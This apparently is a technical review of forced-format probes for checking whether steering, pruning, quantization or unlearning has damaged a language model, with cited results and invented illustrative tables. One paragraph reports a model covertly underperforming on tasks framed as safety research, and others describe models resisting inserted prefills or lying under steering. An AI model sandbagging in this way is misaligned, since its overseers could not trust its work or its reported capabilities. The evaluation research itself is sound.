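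A forced-format probe has little chance of catching the invented facts, because a model that can write a well-formed sentence about an event that never happened can probably also answer "true" or "false". To find them, a tester has to compare the summary with its source. The probe should catch the repetition more easily, because a vector strong enough to make the model repeat the same few words throughout a reply will probably also make it write them where the answer belongs.

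Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, compared judged coherence with three standard tests. They steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B towards and away from six traits, including evil, sycophancy and humour. They had GPT-4.1-mini grade replies to 200 prompts per trait and averaged the grades over five runs. Coherence declined in both directions, but it collapsed earlier and more steeply when they steered towards a trait.

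The other tests mostly did not show this pattern. For every trait except hallucination, MMLU scores fell by no more than 0.5 percent, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. IFEval scores fell modestly, and only after coherence had started to collapse. For Qwen, the perplexity of the steered replies under the unsteered model rose about equally in both steering directions, although coherence fell much faster in one. For Llama, perplexity followed coherence more closely.

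This is strong evidence that a model can pass a short-answer test while its longer replies are incoherent. The models generated their MMLU answers by always taking the most probable token, so stable scores mean that they still produced valid answers to most questions. A forced-format probe would probably have passed them too. But the test may have understated the steering's effect, because Izawa and colleagues applied the vector to the tokens of the reply, and a one-letter answer has hardly any.

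The number of steered tokens made a large difference in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The paper tested ways to make models rely on a supplied document when it contradicted what they had learned in training. The methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that splits a model's activations into many separate features. The paper's own method changes a few features, while an older one called SPARE changes many. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two unrelated tests when SPARE steered only the last token of the prompt and when it steered every token.

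| Model | MMLU, unsteered | MMLU, last token | MMLU, all tokens | GSM8K, unsteered | GSM8K, last token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 64.1 | 64.2 | 24.2 | 38.2 | 33.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.4 | 64.3 | 30.1 | 40.9 | 37.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.6 | 68.9 | 23.0 | 62.6 | 53.0 |

When every token was steered, accuracy on MMLU fell close to the 25 percent expected from guessing, and the models produced fragments of web addresses such as "www.://". A forced-format probe should catch this kind of breakdown, because a model about to write "www" puts little probability on any permitted answer. An MMLU score of 25 percent is not enough to identify it, because a model that had forgotten everything but still answered with a letter would get the same score. Answer mass would separate the two cases. Gemma scored exactly 22.95 percent with two different sets of steered features, which would happen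 if it favoured the same letter on every question in both cases.

Steering only the last token of the prompt left MMLU scores almost unchanged, even though the model predicts its answer from that position. With only a short-answer test, all three models would have seemed to still work. The damage appeared when the models had to write out a calculation. Gemma lost almost ten points on GSM8K, far more than sampling error could explain, though Llama-3.1-8B's loss of three points could be partly chance.

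### Models with missing layers

Removing whole layers, a crude form of ablation, separates choosing an answer from writing one more sharply than steering does. Language models often have between 30 and 80 layers, which process activations in sequence. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed the blocks of layers that changed the activations least, then briefly retrained the models to repair the mismatch between the layers on either side of the gap. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, barely changed until about half the layers were gone from Llama 2 models, 35 percent from Mistral-7B or 20 percent from Qwen models, then fell abruptly to chance. Accuracy on GSM8K, where the model writes out solutions to math problems, fell with any amount of pruning.

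Perplexity would have given a third result. In the retrained models, average loss on web text rose slowly and smoothly with more pruning, even past the point where MMLU accuracy collapsed. A pruned model could therefore predict ordinary text fairly well and still do no better than chance on exam questions.

GSM8K differs from MMLU in subject and difficulty as well as in requiring written solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing. Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, came closer by scoring the same MMLU questions in different ways. They removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. When they ranked the options by probability, only the first few layers seemed to matter. When the models had to generate their answers, removing middle and deep layers also caused large losses in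 accuracy. Some of those losses may come from replies in which the scoring program couldn't find an answer, but a user would have trouble with those replies too.

Much smaller cuts can do similar damage to reasoning. Each layer contains attention heads, parallel units that bring in information from earlier tokens. Removing one of the 32 heads in a late layer of Qwen3-8B could lower its GSM8K accuracy by about 60 percentage points. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) reports that removing a few layers can leave knowledge test scores stable but cause severe failures on tests that need long reasoning, where the model gets stuck in loops and corrects itself less.

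Compounding errors are not the whole explanation for these results. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, also removed single layers and checked the replies for repetition. Near the sharpest drops in maths and coding scores, the text from Llama and Qwen models was mostly intact. Summaries of news articles also held up well, which would be surprising if every extra token carried the same risk of failure. Removing one layer from Mistral-7B greatly increased repetition without lowering task scores, because the model gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself.

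The pruned models had become worse at arithmetic. In one neatly laid out solution, a pruned model multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364. Shrestha and colleagues confirmed the problem with what was in effect a forced-answer test. They gave models prompts such as "Question: What is (7 + 5) - 6? Answer:" and checked which digit had the highest probability. Across three model families, removing a quarter of the layers cut accuracy from 72.5 to 29 percent. Retraining on the original models' replies raised it only to 51.1 percent.

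A single token revealed the damage because the question tested the missing skill. Answer mass alone could have missed it, since a wrong digit is still a permitted answer. In longer calculations, each added step makes an error more likely. If damage lowered a model's accuracy from 99 to 90 percent per step, its chance of completing eight steps correctly would fall from 92 to 43 percent.

Retraining made multiple-choice tests an even worse guide to how well the models did when they had to write their answers. After losing a quarter of its layers and getting the best general retraining, Llama-3.1-8B kept about 90 percent of its original performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63 percent on tests that required writing. In a separate trial, Shrestha and colleagues retrained the pruned model specifically on GSM8K problems, which raised its accuracy from 0.9 to 51.5 percent, still well below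 the original model's 79.3 percent.

Narrower ablations can leave both short answers and long text intact. When Izawa and colleagues zeroed the output of a few attention heads they had found to control a model's persona, the persona faded but coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. The gap between short-answer and long-text performance therefore depends on what the experimenter removes.

### Quantized models

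Studies of quantization show that free text can also be a less sensitive test than forced answers. The model that had lost "dirge" still wrote fluently, and the grades Dutta and colleagues collected for Llama-2-13B's free replies did not reflect the changes in many of its exam answers.

In Felicio's decoding experiment, total variation measured on supplied text predicted how often a large model would accept a smaller one's proposals. But the large model replaced every token it rejected, so the smaller model's errors could not build up. The experiment therefore doesn't show that measurements on supplied text carry over to text that models write themselves.

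### Which way the inference runs

A low answer mass is direct evidence about how the model writes freely, because the probe measures the same probabilities that the model would sample from. If answer mass is 0.10 after "Answer:", nine in ten sampled replies that reach that point will continue with something other than a permitted answer. If the original model's answer mass is 0.99 at the same point, the intervention has clearly disturbed the reply.

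How far the disturbance extends is less certain, because answer mass can be almost zero at one position in a usable reply, as with Qwen3-4B's "A" followed by "50". A tester can check for this by reading a few complete replies or trying other questions and prefills. If answer mass collapses on all the questions and prefills while the original model does well, and the most probable tokens are fragments like "www", general breakdown is by far the most likely explanation.

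A high answer mass supports a much weaker conclusion, ruling out only the most severe damage at the position tested. The steered models that lost coherence and the pruned models that lost arithmetic could still produce short answers in the right form. A pass is stronger evidence if the model has first written a long stretch of reasoning under the intervention, and if the question tests the skill the tester cares about. Checking an altered model that has to write summaries or solve problems in several steps requires having it do those tasks.

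None of the experiments on altered models described above both measured answer mass and graded long replies as the intervention grew stronger. The comparison would need one model and one steering vector, with the strength raised in small steps. At each step, the experimenter would measure answer mass on prefilled questions and grade a set of long replies for repetition, relevance and accuracy. The results would show which measure changes first, and how often a model passes the probe but writes badly. SteerScope could supply much of this data, because the passes it already runs could also give the total probability on the MMLU options.

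## Does the probe change what it measures?

A forced-format probe puts the model in a situation it might never reach by itself. The tester writes part of the reply, decides when the reasoning stops, and chooses which answers count. These choices can hide damage or make a healthy model look broken.

### Text the model did not choose

A prefill can restore a format that the altered model would have lost. In *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON*, an article on Hugging Face, Panahi (2026) tried to get a model with half a billion parameters to list the personal details in a text as JSON by steering it in a direction meant to make its output more like JSON. Only 24.4 percent of the steered outputs were valid, compared with 86.8 percent without steering. In the sample output, quotation marks are missing or in the wrong places, as in `{"text: john@example.com`. A probe that prefilled `{"choice":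 ` would have supplied almost all the punctuation, leaving the model little chance to make such errors.

These figures suggest that steering can damage a strict format, but they don't show how often it does. Panahi tried four steering strengths but doesn't state which one produced the 24.4 percent, and gives only estimates for another experiment. The steering vector came from comparing well-formed, correct answers with answers that were malformed or wrong, so it mixed format with accuracy. The article also reports no comparison with a random vector.

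The probe code by wassname could hide such damage. If the model closes its reasoning and then writes something other than JSON, the code discards that text and puts a clean `{"choice": ` in its place. Recording whether the model begins the JSON unaided would reveal the damage. The code does record this, but it also counts a reply as a failure when the model runs out of tokens while still reasoning, before it could begin an answer. Suppose 60 of 100 replies close their reasoning and 54 of those go on to the JSON. The code would report 54 percent, although the model began the JSON in 90 percent of the replies that closed their reasoning.

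A tester can also measure how likely the model was to write the prefill itself. The pass that gives the answer mass $m$ also gives a probability for each prefill token $w_1, \dots, w_k$, so the chance of this exact prefill followed by a permitted answer is

$$m\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(w_j \mid w_{<j})$$

where each probability also depends on the prompt and reasoning. Suppose a prefill has four tokens. If the original model gives each a probability of 0.97 and has an answer mass of 0.99, the result is 0.88. If the altered model gives each 0.60 and has an answer mass of 0.95, the result is 0.12. Answer mass has fallen by only four points, but the model has mostly stopped producing the format by itself. Other valid spacings would lower the result for both models, so only the comparison matters.

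A prefill can also disturb a healthy model, because models predict differently after text they didn't write. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) had five large chat models read one another's replies to the same prompts. Every model's predictions had the lowest entropy (least uncertainty) on its own replies. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion. In another test, they asked a model to think of a food and then began its answer with "Haggis is". The model was less certain about the rest of the reply than when the question had asked about haggis.

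Models can sometimes identify inserted text when asked. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 identified 9 to 35 percent of prefills that argued against its usual preferences, such as its preference for indie games over blockbusters, and did not flag any untouched replies. When the experimenters inserted reasoning for the opposite choice, the model still moved away from that choice 48.6 percent of the time, often without identifying the insertion.

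A short JSON opening should cause less trouble, because it favors neither answer and follows the format specified in the question. Wang and colleagues also found much less resistance when a prefill agreed with the model's preference. But a tester should check the raw text sent to the model. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the testing software added hidden tags to earlier replies, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited the tags as a sign that the replies weren't its own.

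### Cutting the reasoning short

The reasoning budget determines how much text the intervention can affect before the forced answer. According to wassname, a budget of 4 tokens gives nearly the same log-ratios as no reasoning, because the text has hardly any room to diverge. At 32 tokens it can diverge, but the sample in the notes has only begun a list that restates the request. The later code allows 128 tokens, which may be enough to finish a brief argument.

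If the budget runs out in the middle of a thought, the model may continue the thought instead of answering. wassname suggests trying 64 tokens when a 32-token budget gives an answer mass below 0.5. The added sentence "I should answer now." is also meant to prompt an answer, because models handle a bare closing marker less smoothly.

A fixed budget may also treat two models unequally. If steering makes a model wordier, it will be cut off at an earlier point in its reasoning than the original model. Truncation can lower scores sharply. In an accidental example from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a book on testing and running such models, Qwen3-8B scored 27.2 percent on GSM8K because its long reasoning hit the token limit before it reached an answer, but 90.9 percent with the reasoning mode off. The remedy is to try several budgets on both models and record how often each finishes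 on its own.

At another researcher's suggestion, wassname later sketched a version that interrupts the model with a new user message. The model reasons for up to 256 tokens, the user asks "True or false?", and a new reply begins with `{"Answer":`. The words that force the answer now come from the user, so the model doesn't have to continue from a sentence it supposedly wrote. The answer format also doesn't appear in the prompt until the reasoning ends.

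The sketch is not ready to use. It adds the user's message without first closing the model's reasoning or its turn, which breaks the usual order of the chat template. With some models, applying the template to the new messages alone may also insert a second system prompt. wassname gives no results for this version, so a tester would have to run both versions on the original model to see which disturbs it less.

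### Where one token ends and the next begins

A single space at the end of the prefill can give a healthy model a low answer mass. Many tokenizers store a word together with the space before it, so " true" is one token in `{"choice": true}`. If the prefill ends in a space, the model has to continue with "true" alone, a split that was rare in its training data. The JSON prefill in wassname's code ends in a space, while the one in the interruption sketch ends at the colon. To check a prefill, the tester can tokenize it alone and then tokenize the complete answer, which should begin with the same tokens.

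Missing answer variants have the same effect. The code looks up each spelling and keeps only its last token. This works when a line break and "true" are separate tokens. It would fail for an answer such as "acceptable" if the tokenizer splits it into "accept" and "able", because the code would count "able" when the model's next token would be "accept".

The markers around the reasoning cause further problems. In Qwen3.5 the closing marker is a single token, and wassname warns that some tokenizers don't recognise it when the tester types it as ordinary characters. The model's template already opens the reasoning, so the later code, which always adds an opening marker, would add a second. The code also strips special tokens from the reply before it searches for the closing marker, so if a tokenizer classes that marker as special, the search always fails and the model appears never to finish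 its reasoning.

Printing the token IDs for one complete prompt reveals most of these faults. Running the same prompt on the original model should reveal the rest, since a badly placed space will usually lower that model's answer mass too.

### Which tokens the intervention changes

Quantization and unlearning change the weights, so they affect every token the model processes, whereas steering and ablation of activations affect only the tokens where the experimenter applies them. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, described in the previous section, MMLU accuracy hardly changed when they steered only the last token of the prompt but collapsed when they steered every token.

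The difference comes from attention, the part of the model that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. At each layer, the model computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. It compares each later token with the earlier keys to set each earlier token's weight, then takes the weighted sum of their values. Software caches the keys and values so that the model doesn't have to recompute them.

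Steering during the question changes stored keys and values that the model uses for the rest of the reply, and turning the steering off before the answer doesn't restore them. If the experimenter steers only the last token, the model still draws on unaltered states from the question. If the experimenter steers only the prefill, the model draws on unaltered states from both the question and the reasoning.

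G. and Lindsey showed that these states can strongly affect an answer. They asked a model to report whether someone had prefilled its reply, then replaced the stored states for the question with those from a different question that fitted the prefill. The text of the reply stayed the same. Before the replacement, the model gave a probability of 0.56 to 0.99 to the correct report that its reply was prefilled, across five topics. After the replacement, this probability fell below 0.01 on four topics and to 0.16 on the fifth.

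A report of a steering experiment should state which tokens the experimenter steered, and the probe should steer the same tokens as the experiment it checks. The main code processes the whole text again, but wassname's interruption sketch reuses the cache, so changing the strength halfway through would leave a mix of states from the old and new strengths.

A tester can separate damage to the reasoning from damage to the answer by having each model write its own reasoning and then scoring both texts with both models, with an empty cache each time. These answer masses are invented:

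| Reasoning written by | Scored by original model | Scored by altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Altered model | 0.60 | 0.55 |

Here the altered model can still answer correctly when given sound reasoning, and even the original model has trouble answering when given the altered model's text, so most of the damage is in the reasoning.

### Decoders that make every answer valid

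Programs that need JSON often use constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero and rescales the rest. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

$$p_C(i) = \frac{p_i}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{j \in V_C} p_j$$

where $V_C$ is the set of permitted tokens. At the point where the answer belongs, $Z$ is the answer mass. The decoder divides out the very quantity that the probe measures.

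Suppose a damaged model gives "true" a probability of 0.10 and "false" 0.02. After masking, the probabilities are 0.83 and 0.17. A healthy model that started with 0.82 and 0.16 ends up with almost the same values. Both models now produce valid output every time, although before masking the answer mass was 0.12 in the damaged model and 0.98 in the healthy one. Masking doesn't change the log-ratio, because it divides both probabilities by the same number.

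The remedy is to save $Z$ at every step before masking. The product of these values is the chance that the model would have kept to the format without the mask along that particular reply.

With answers longer than one token, masking also changes the relative probabilities of the valid answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 must continue with zeros. That leaves 17 valid strings, 16 of which start with 1. A model that assigns every string the same probability should produce 00000 one time in 17. But the mask allows either digit first, so the model starts with 0 half the time. The mask then allows only zeros, so the model produces 00000 half the time.

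Valid output is also weak evidence that the content is right. *Inference for Reasoning Models* reports that, in a test of calls to software tools, enforcing the format raised Qwen3-8B's valid calls from 84.5 to 100 percent, but its correct calls only from 52.0 to 57.5 percent. When Panahi added a constrained decoder to a fine-tuned model, valid output rose from 98 to 100 percent, but the model's score for finding personal details fell from 0.90 to 0.86. Even with the decoder, a separate program had to repair 13.8 percent of the outputs.

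### What a strict format costs

Strict formats can lower the accuracy of unaltered models. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Let Me Speak Freely?* that several models reasoned worse when they had to reply in a structured format. Llama-3-8B solved 75.1 percent of GSM8K problems in plain text and 48.9 percent in JSON with prescribed fields. Structured formats sometimes helped on classification tasks, where they kept models to the permitted labels. Part of the harm to reasoning came from the order of the fields. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always wrote its answer before its reasons, so the reasons could not inform the answer.

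Later studies disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it does more harm. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested 72 combinations of open model, task and format, and found a significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared even when they requested the format without enforcing it. The request lowered scores by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcement lowered them by another 1.6. Most recent closed models lost little or nothing from the request.

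*Inference for Reasoning Models* reports the opposite pattern on GSM8K. Asking for JSON raised accuracy in two of three models and lowered it by 3.4 points in the third. Enforcing the format then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B and 25.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B.

Nguyen and colleagues found that masking did no harm when they kept the prompt and the expected format the same. They also proved that, for a fixed piece of reasoning, masking can't lower the probability of a correct answer that satisfies the format, because it divides that probability by numbers no greater than 1. The proof doesn't cover masks that also restrict the reasoning, and that restriction may explain Llama's large loss.

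The loss in accuracy from a required format also depends on how hard the task is for the model. In Fan (2026), *Capacity, Not Format*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved about 89 percent of a set of hard maths problems whether or not it had to answer in JSON, while Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 percent with JSON. Equally detailed instructions in ordinary prose left Haiku at 80.7 percent. Much of Haiku's loss came from running out of tokens, but GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even when it had enough tokens. When Haiku reasoned freely and wrote the JSON afterwards, it recovered about 80 percent of the loss.

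The same format could lower the altered model's score more than the original's, because an intervention that weakens a model brings it closer to its limits. Subtracting the original's score would then not remove the effect of the format. Letting the model reason before it formats its answer reduces the problem. Both versions of wassname's probe do this, though only the interruption version avoids mentioning the format in advance.

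### The order of the options

Models also favour certain letters and positions in multiple-choice questions. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. An early 30-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy rose from 53.1 to 68.2 percent when the answer was always A, and fell to 41.2 percent when it was always D. The researchers attribute most of this to a preference for the letters themselves, since removing the letters reduced the bias much more than shuffling them.

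Newer models still change their answers when the options are reordered. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, rotated the options on MMLU and found that at least one order produced a different answer on 20 percent of questions for GPT-4.1 mini, 23 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 55 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. When Llama reasoned before answering, its accuracy varied much less with the position of the correct answer, but 53 percent of its answers still changed.

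Damage can make such preferences stronger. In *Bits or permutations?*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) quantized two small Qwen3 models and asked each question with the options in several orders. On a question about what would be most useful during a power failure, the smaller model, after 4-bit quantization, chose A in all four rotations, whichever option was listed there. When Khan and colleagues averaged the probabilities over the four orders, the correct option, torches and batteries, had the highest probability.

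| Qwen3-0.6B | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, four orders averaged | Answer mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 49.4% | 54.8% | 78.7% |
| 4 bits | 35.1% | 47.8% | 56.7% |
| Random noise, first draw | 38.6% | 45.4% | 93.5% |
| Random noise, second draw | 33.4% | 44.5% | 44.3% |

With one order, quantization seems to lower accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, but the loss averaged over four orders is 7.0 points. About half of the apparent loss therefore came from a stronger preference for certain letters. The noise in the last two rows was as large as the error from 4-bit quantization. It lowered accuracy in both draws but raised answer mass in one and lowered it in the other, so answer mass did not reliably indicate accuracy here.

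Rotating the options so that each appears once under every letter takes four passes for a four-option question and two for a true-or-false question. Zheng and colleagues also offer a method that needs fewer passes. It estimates the model's preference for each letter from a small share of the questions, then divides the model's letter probabilities on the remaining questions by that estimate. The altered model needs its own estimate because the intervention may have changed the preference.

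### Access to prefills and probabilities

A tester comparing results with a commercial model may not be able to use a prefill or read probabilities. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that accepted prefills through OpenRouter, which offers many companies' models through one interface. Claude Opus 4.5 was among the models they tested, but some closed models did not accept a prefill within their reasoning.

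Probabilities are harder to obtain. *GYROval* (2026), a test of models' cultural values, notes that commercial interfaces rarely provide them for the answer options. Hanna and Feng didn't have full access to them and took a majority vote over the option orders. Providers can change what they allow between model versions, so a tester needs to check the documentation for the exact version. Without probabilities, the tester can sample several replies per question and count how many are valid, though the result is noisier.

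### A test that varies the probe

The best protection against all these effects is to vary the probe and run every version on both models. A tester can start with one standard version and change one thing at a time: the chat template's layout, the reasoning budget or the answer format. With five versions and 100 questions, this takes 1,000 probes for the two models. The invented results below compare an original model with two altered copies:

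| Version of the probe | Original | Copy X | Copy Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON prefill after 128 tokens of reasoning | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| JSON prefill, no reasoning | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.52 |
| Interruption by a new user message | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| "Answer:" in place of JSON | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Share of finished replies that begin the JSON unaided | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 |

The first four rows give answer mass. If the original model had scored badly in any row, the tester would need to fix that version of the probe before using it. Copy Y scores badly in every version, which suggests general damage. Copy X scores well when the tester supplies the JSON but rarely starts it on its own, so the standard version alone would have missed the change. Copy X's low score after "Answer:" could come from a spelling of the answer that the tester didn't count or from a real loss of format. Checking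 the most likely tokens at that position would help tell which.

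## Is the model broken, unwilling or changed as intended?

If answer mass stays low with every prefill, format and reasoning budget, the probe is probably not at fault. The model may be broken, but it may also be declining to answer, or the intervention may have removed exactly the knowledge the experimenter wanted to remove. A high answer mass is also ambiguous, because a model can keep to the format while many of its answers change.

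### Where the missing probability went

The quickest clue is which tokens gained the probability that the permitted answers lost. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, measure a model's tendency to refuse by the probability of a few tokens that often open a refusal, such as "I" and "cannot". They designed the measure for making steering vectors safer, but a tester can use a similar list to split next-token probability into three shares. In these invented examples, answer mass is 0.20 each time:

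| Likely cause | Permitted answers | Refusal openings | Everything else | Most probable other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.06 | "I", "Sorry" |
| Breakdown | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.79 | "www", "the", a full stop |
| Uncertainty | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.77 | "unknown", "maybe" |

Whether uncertainty is a fault depends on the question. "Unknown" is a sensible answer if the model has just unlearned the fact being asked about, but it is a strange answer to "Is Paris in France?"

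The token "I" is weak evidence of refusal, since "I think it's true" starts the same way. A few more tokens usually show whether the model is refusing. Li and Kasneci keep only the first four tokens of each reply to a safety-related prompt, because refusals tend to be recognizable by then.

A prefill can hide a refusal. A model has hardly any room to decline after `{"choice": `, so an unwilling one may complete the JSON as usual. Llama-2-7B similarly favoured a letter on moral questions that it refused to answer in writing. The refusal share is therefore more informative at the start of the reply, before the prefill.

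A model can also be unwilling to do a task without ever refusing it. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, and about 16 percent in matched tasks presented as capabilities research. A model that had simply lost the skill should have done equally badly under both descriptions.

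### Questions at different distances from the target

Suppose an experimenter wants a model to forget the rules of chess and nothing else. The tester can ask about the target ("Can a bishop move diagonally?"), about something near it ("Do draughts players take turns?") and about something unrelated ("Is Paris in France?"). At each distance, half the questions should have "false" as the right answer. The pattern of results then helps to identify the cause:

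| State of the model | Unrelated facts | Draughts | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgot chess only | Right | Right | At chance |
| Forgot all board games | Right | At chance | At chance |
| Refuses to discuss chess | Right | Right | Refuses, but often right when forced |
| Answers "true" to everything | At chance | At chance | At chance |
| Broken | Low answer mass or many errors | Same | Same |

Reversing the wording of a question exposes a model that always answers "true", and can also help distinguish a model that lies from one that has lost its knowledge. A lying model changes its answer when the wording is reversed, as a working model does, but is wrong both times. A broken model is more likely to contradict itself. If a model gets only 10 of 100 balanced true-or-false questions right, it must still have knowledge of many of the answers, because guessing would give about 50.

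These comparisons only work if the original model can answer the questions in the required format. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026), found that unsteered Gemma-2-2B scored zero on GSM8K, mainly because it didn't follow the answer format, though it often solved the problem. No intervention could lower that score, so the score could not reveal damage. When they graded the answers more leniently, the steered and unsteered models did about equally well.

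### Control questions in AntiPaSTO

Clark added control questions to the moral dilemmas in *AntiPaSTO* to check whether steering for honesty changed anything else. The controls covered maths and arbitrary preferences. One asks the model to choose blue or red as its favourite colour, proposes blue as the answer, and lets the model reply only yes or no.

Steering Gemma-3-1B changed 29.9 percent of its answers to questions about honesty and 47.0 percent of its control answers, which should have stayed the same. The "Pmass" column shows 0.95. If Pmass is answer mass, the model kept to the format almost perfectly even though nearly half its control answers changed.

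However, the paper's two meanings of "pmass" are incompatible. The column is supposed to give the minimum probability mass at the two steering extremes, but the overall steering score uses the probability that steering moved:

$$\text{pmass}_\alpha = \sum_y \bigl|P(y \mid \alpha) - P(y \mid 0)\bigr|$$

The score includes a penalty that divides the smaller of the two extremes' values by a reference value and squares the result. If the reference is the unsteered model, its probability moved is zero by definition, so the penalty would divide by zero. The penalty makes sense if it uses answer mass instead, because it then lowers the score of a method that damages the format.

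The appendix also suggests that Pmass means answer mass. Simple activation addition flipped none of the honesty answers on Gemma-3-270M, yet its Pmass was 0.89. Steering is very unlikely to have moved that much probability without changing any answer, unless it broke the format. Separate probe code by wassname also uses "pmass" for answer mass, although that code did not produce the paper's results.

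The control result needs a check as well. Clark's online summary, *This is the post accompanying an alignment steering paper*, gives 2.1 percent where the paper gives 47.0, with the same overall score of 31.2. The two rates can't both be right for the same runs, but the score's formula offers a rough test. Let $n$ be the share of honesty answers that changed in the intended direction minus the share that changed in the wrong one, and let $a$ be the share of control answers that changed. Leaving out the penalty,

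$$\text{score} = 100 \cdot \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad P = \frac{n}{n+a}, \qquad R = n$$

The paper weights flips by the original model's confidence, which gives $n = 0.253$ for Gemma-3-1B. The score is then about 29 if $a$ is 0.470 and about 40 if $a$ is 0.021, so 0.470 fits the published score of 31.2 better. The same calculation gives 43.7 for Gemma-3-12B, close to its published 43.9. This is only a rough check, because the Gemma-3-1B score averages several runs.

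Even a result of 47.0 percent doesn't show that the model was broken. When Clark prompted Qwen3-4B to be honest or dishonest, without steering, 73.3 percent of its control answers changed and its Pmass was 1.00. A control question about colour has no right answer, and a small shift can reverse a weak preference. If steering adds 0.5 to every log-ratio of yes to no, it flips each answer whose log-ratio was between −0.5 and 0. Asking about red instead of blue would show whether the model's colour preference had changed or only its tendency to say yes.

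A changed answer to a maths question is more worrying, but the control rate doesn't separate maths from preferences. Maths is also a doubtful control for honesty. Clark illustrates the training method with a model that names Berlin as the capital of France when told to be dishonest, and a model steered towards dishonesty might get a sum wrong for the same reason. Clark counts such errors as side effects because the aim was to change only strategic dishonesty about moral matters, but they are not evidence that the model can no longer do arithmetic.

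Results for another model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, are consistent with lying. Its average log-ratio in favour of the correct maths answer was −0.3 when steered towards dishonesty, 0.1 without steering and 0.7 when steered towards honesty. But the unsteered model barely favoured the right answers on average, since 0.1 corresponds to a split of about 52 to 48 between right and wrong answers. These questions are therefore a weak test of whether steering had damaged its arithmetic.

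### Unlearning, where some failure is the aim

After unlearning, a model should fail questions about the forget set and pass those about the retain set. Neighbouring questions cover topics close to the forget set but outside it. For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, these might include what a cell membrane does or how vaccines work. A retain set of general text won't necessarily cover such topics, so a model can do well on it after losing much of ordinary biology.

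One widely used method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It trains the model to produce meaningless activations when it reads forget texts, while a second term in the training objective preserves its behaviour on retain texts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \in \text{forget}}\,\lVert M(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $M(x)$ is the activation at a middle layer, $u$ is a random vector, $c$ sets its length and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the retain texts.

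In *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RMU and eleven other methods to remove biosecurity knowledge from Llama-3-8B. They measured forgetting with WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. They also collected free-form answers to WMDP questions and used a second model to judge whether each one implied the correct answer. The table compares RMU with negative preference optimization (NPO), which lowers the probability of the forget texts relative to the original model.

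| Method | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, free replies | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 27% | 16% | 60% |
| NPO | 28% | 2% | 46% |

The original model scored 70 percent on free replies. RMU and NPO removed the knowledge equally well as measured by multiple choice, because both scores are close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. NPO removed more as measured by free replies, but it scored 14 points lower than RMU on MMLU, which suggests that it also did more general damage. NPO also did substantially worse than RMU on IFEval and GSM8K, which require the model to write.

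One WMDP question shows how different failures can produce the same wrong answer. The original model correctly chose B, and both altered models chose D. When allowed to write freely, the NPO model produced "@nate@nate@nate" and the RMU model produced "it is not the way it is added by someone". Neither reply is a meaningful answer, but the RMU model's reply was at least made of English words.

Fan and colleagues also compared the logits. NPO pushed all four letters down to similarly low values, well below those of the junk tokens the model then wrote. RMU kept the logits closer to the original model's but changed how the letters ranked. Answer mass would therefore help separate the two methods. If a junk token's logit is 5 above every letter's, the four letters together have at most $4e^{-5}$, or about 2.7 percent, of the probability.

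A score near 25 percent can therefore have several causes:

| Cause | Letters chosen | Answer mass | Accuracy if every right answer is D | Free reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost knowledge | Mixed | High | About 25% | Fluent but wrong, or "I don't know" |
| Always answers A | A | High | 0% | May be fluent |
| Gibberish | Often the same letter | Low | Often near 0% or 100% | Unreadable |

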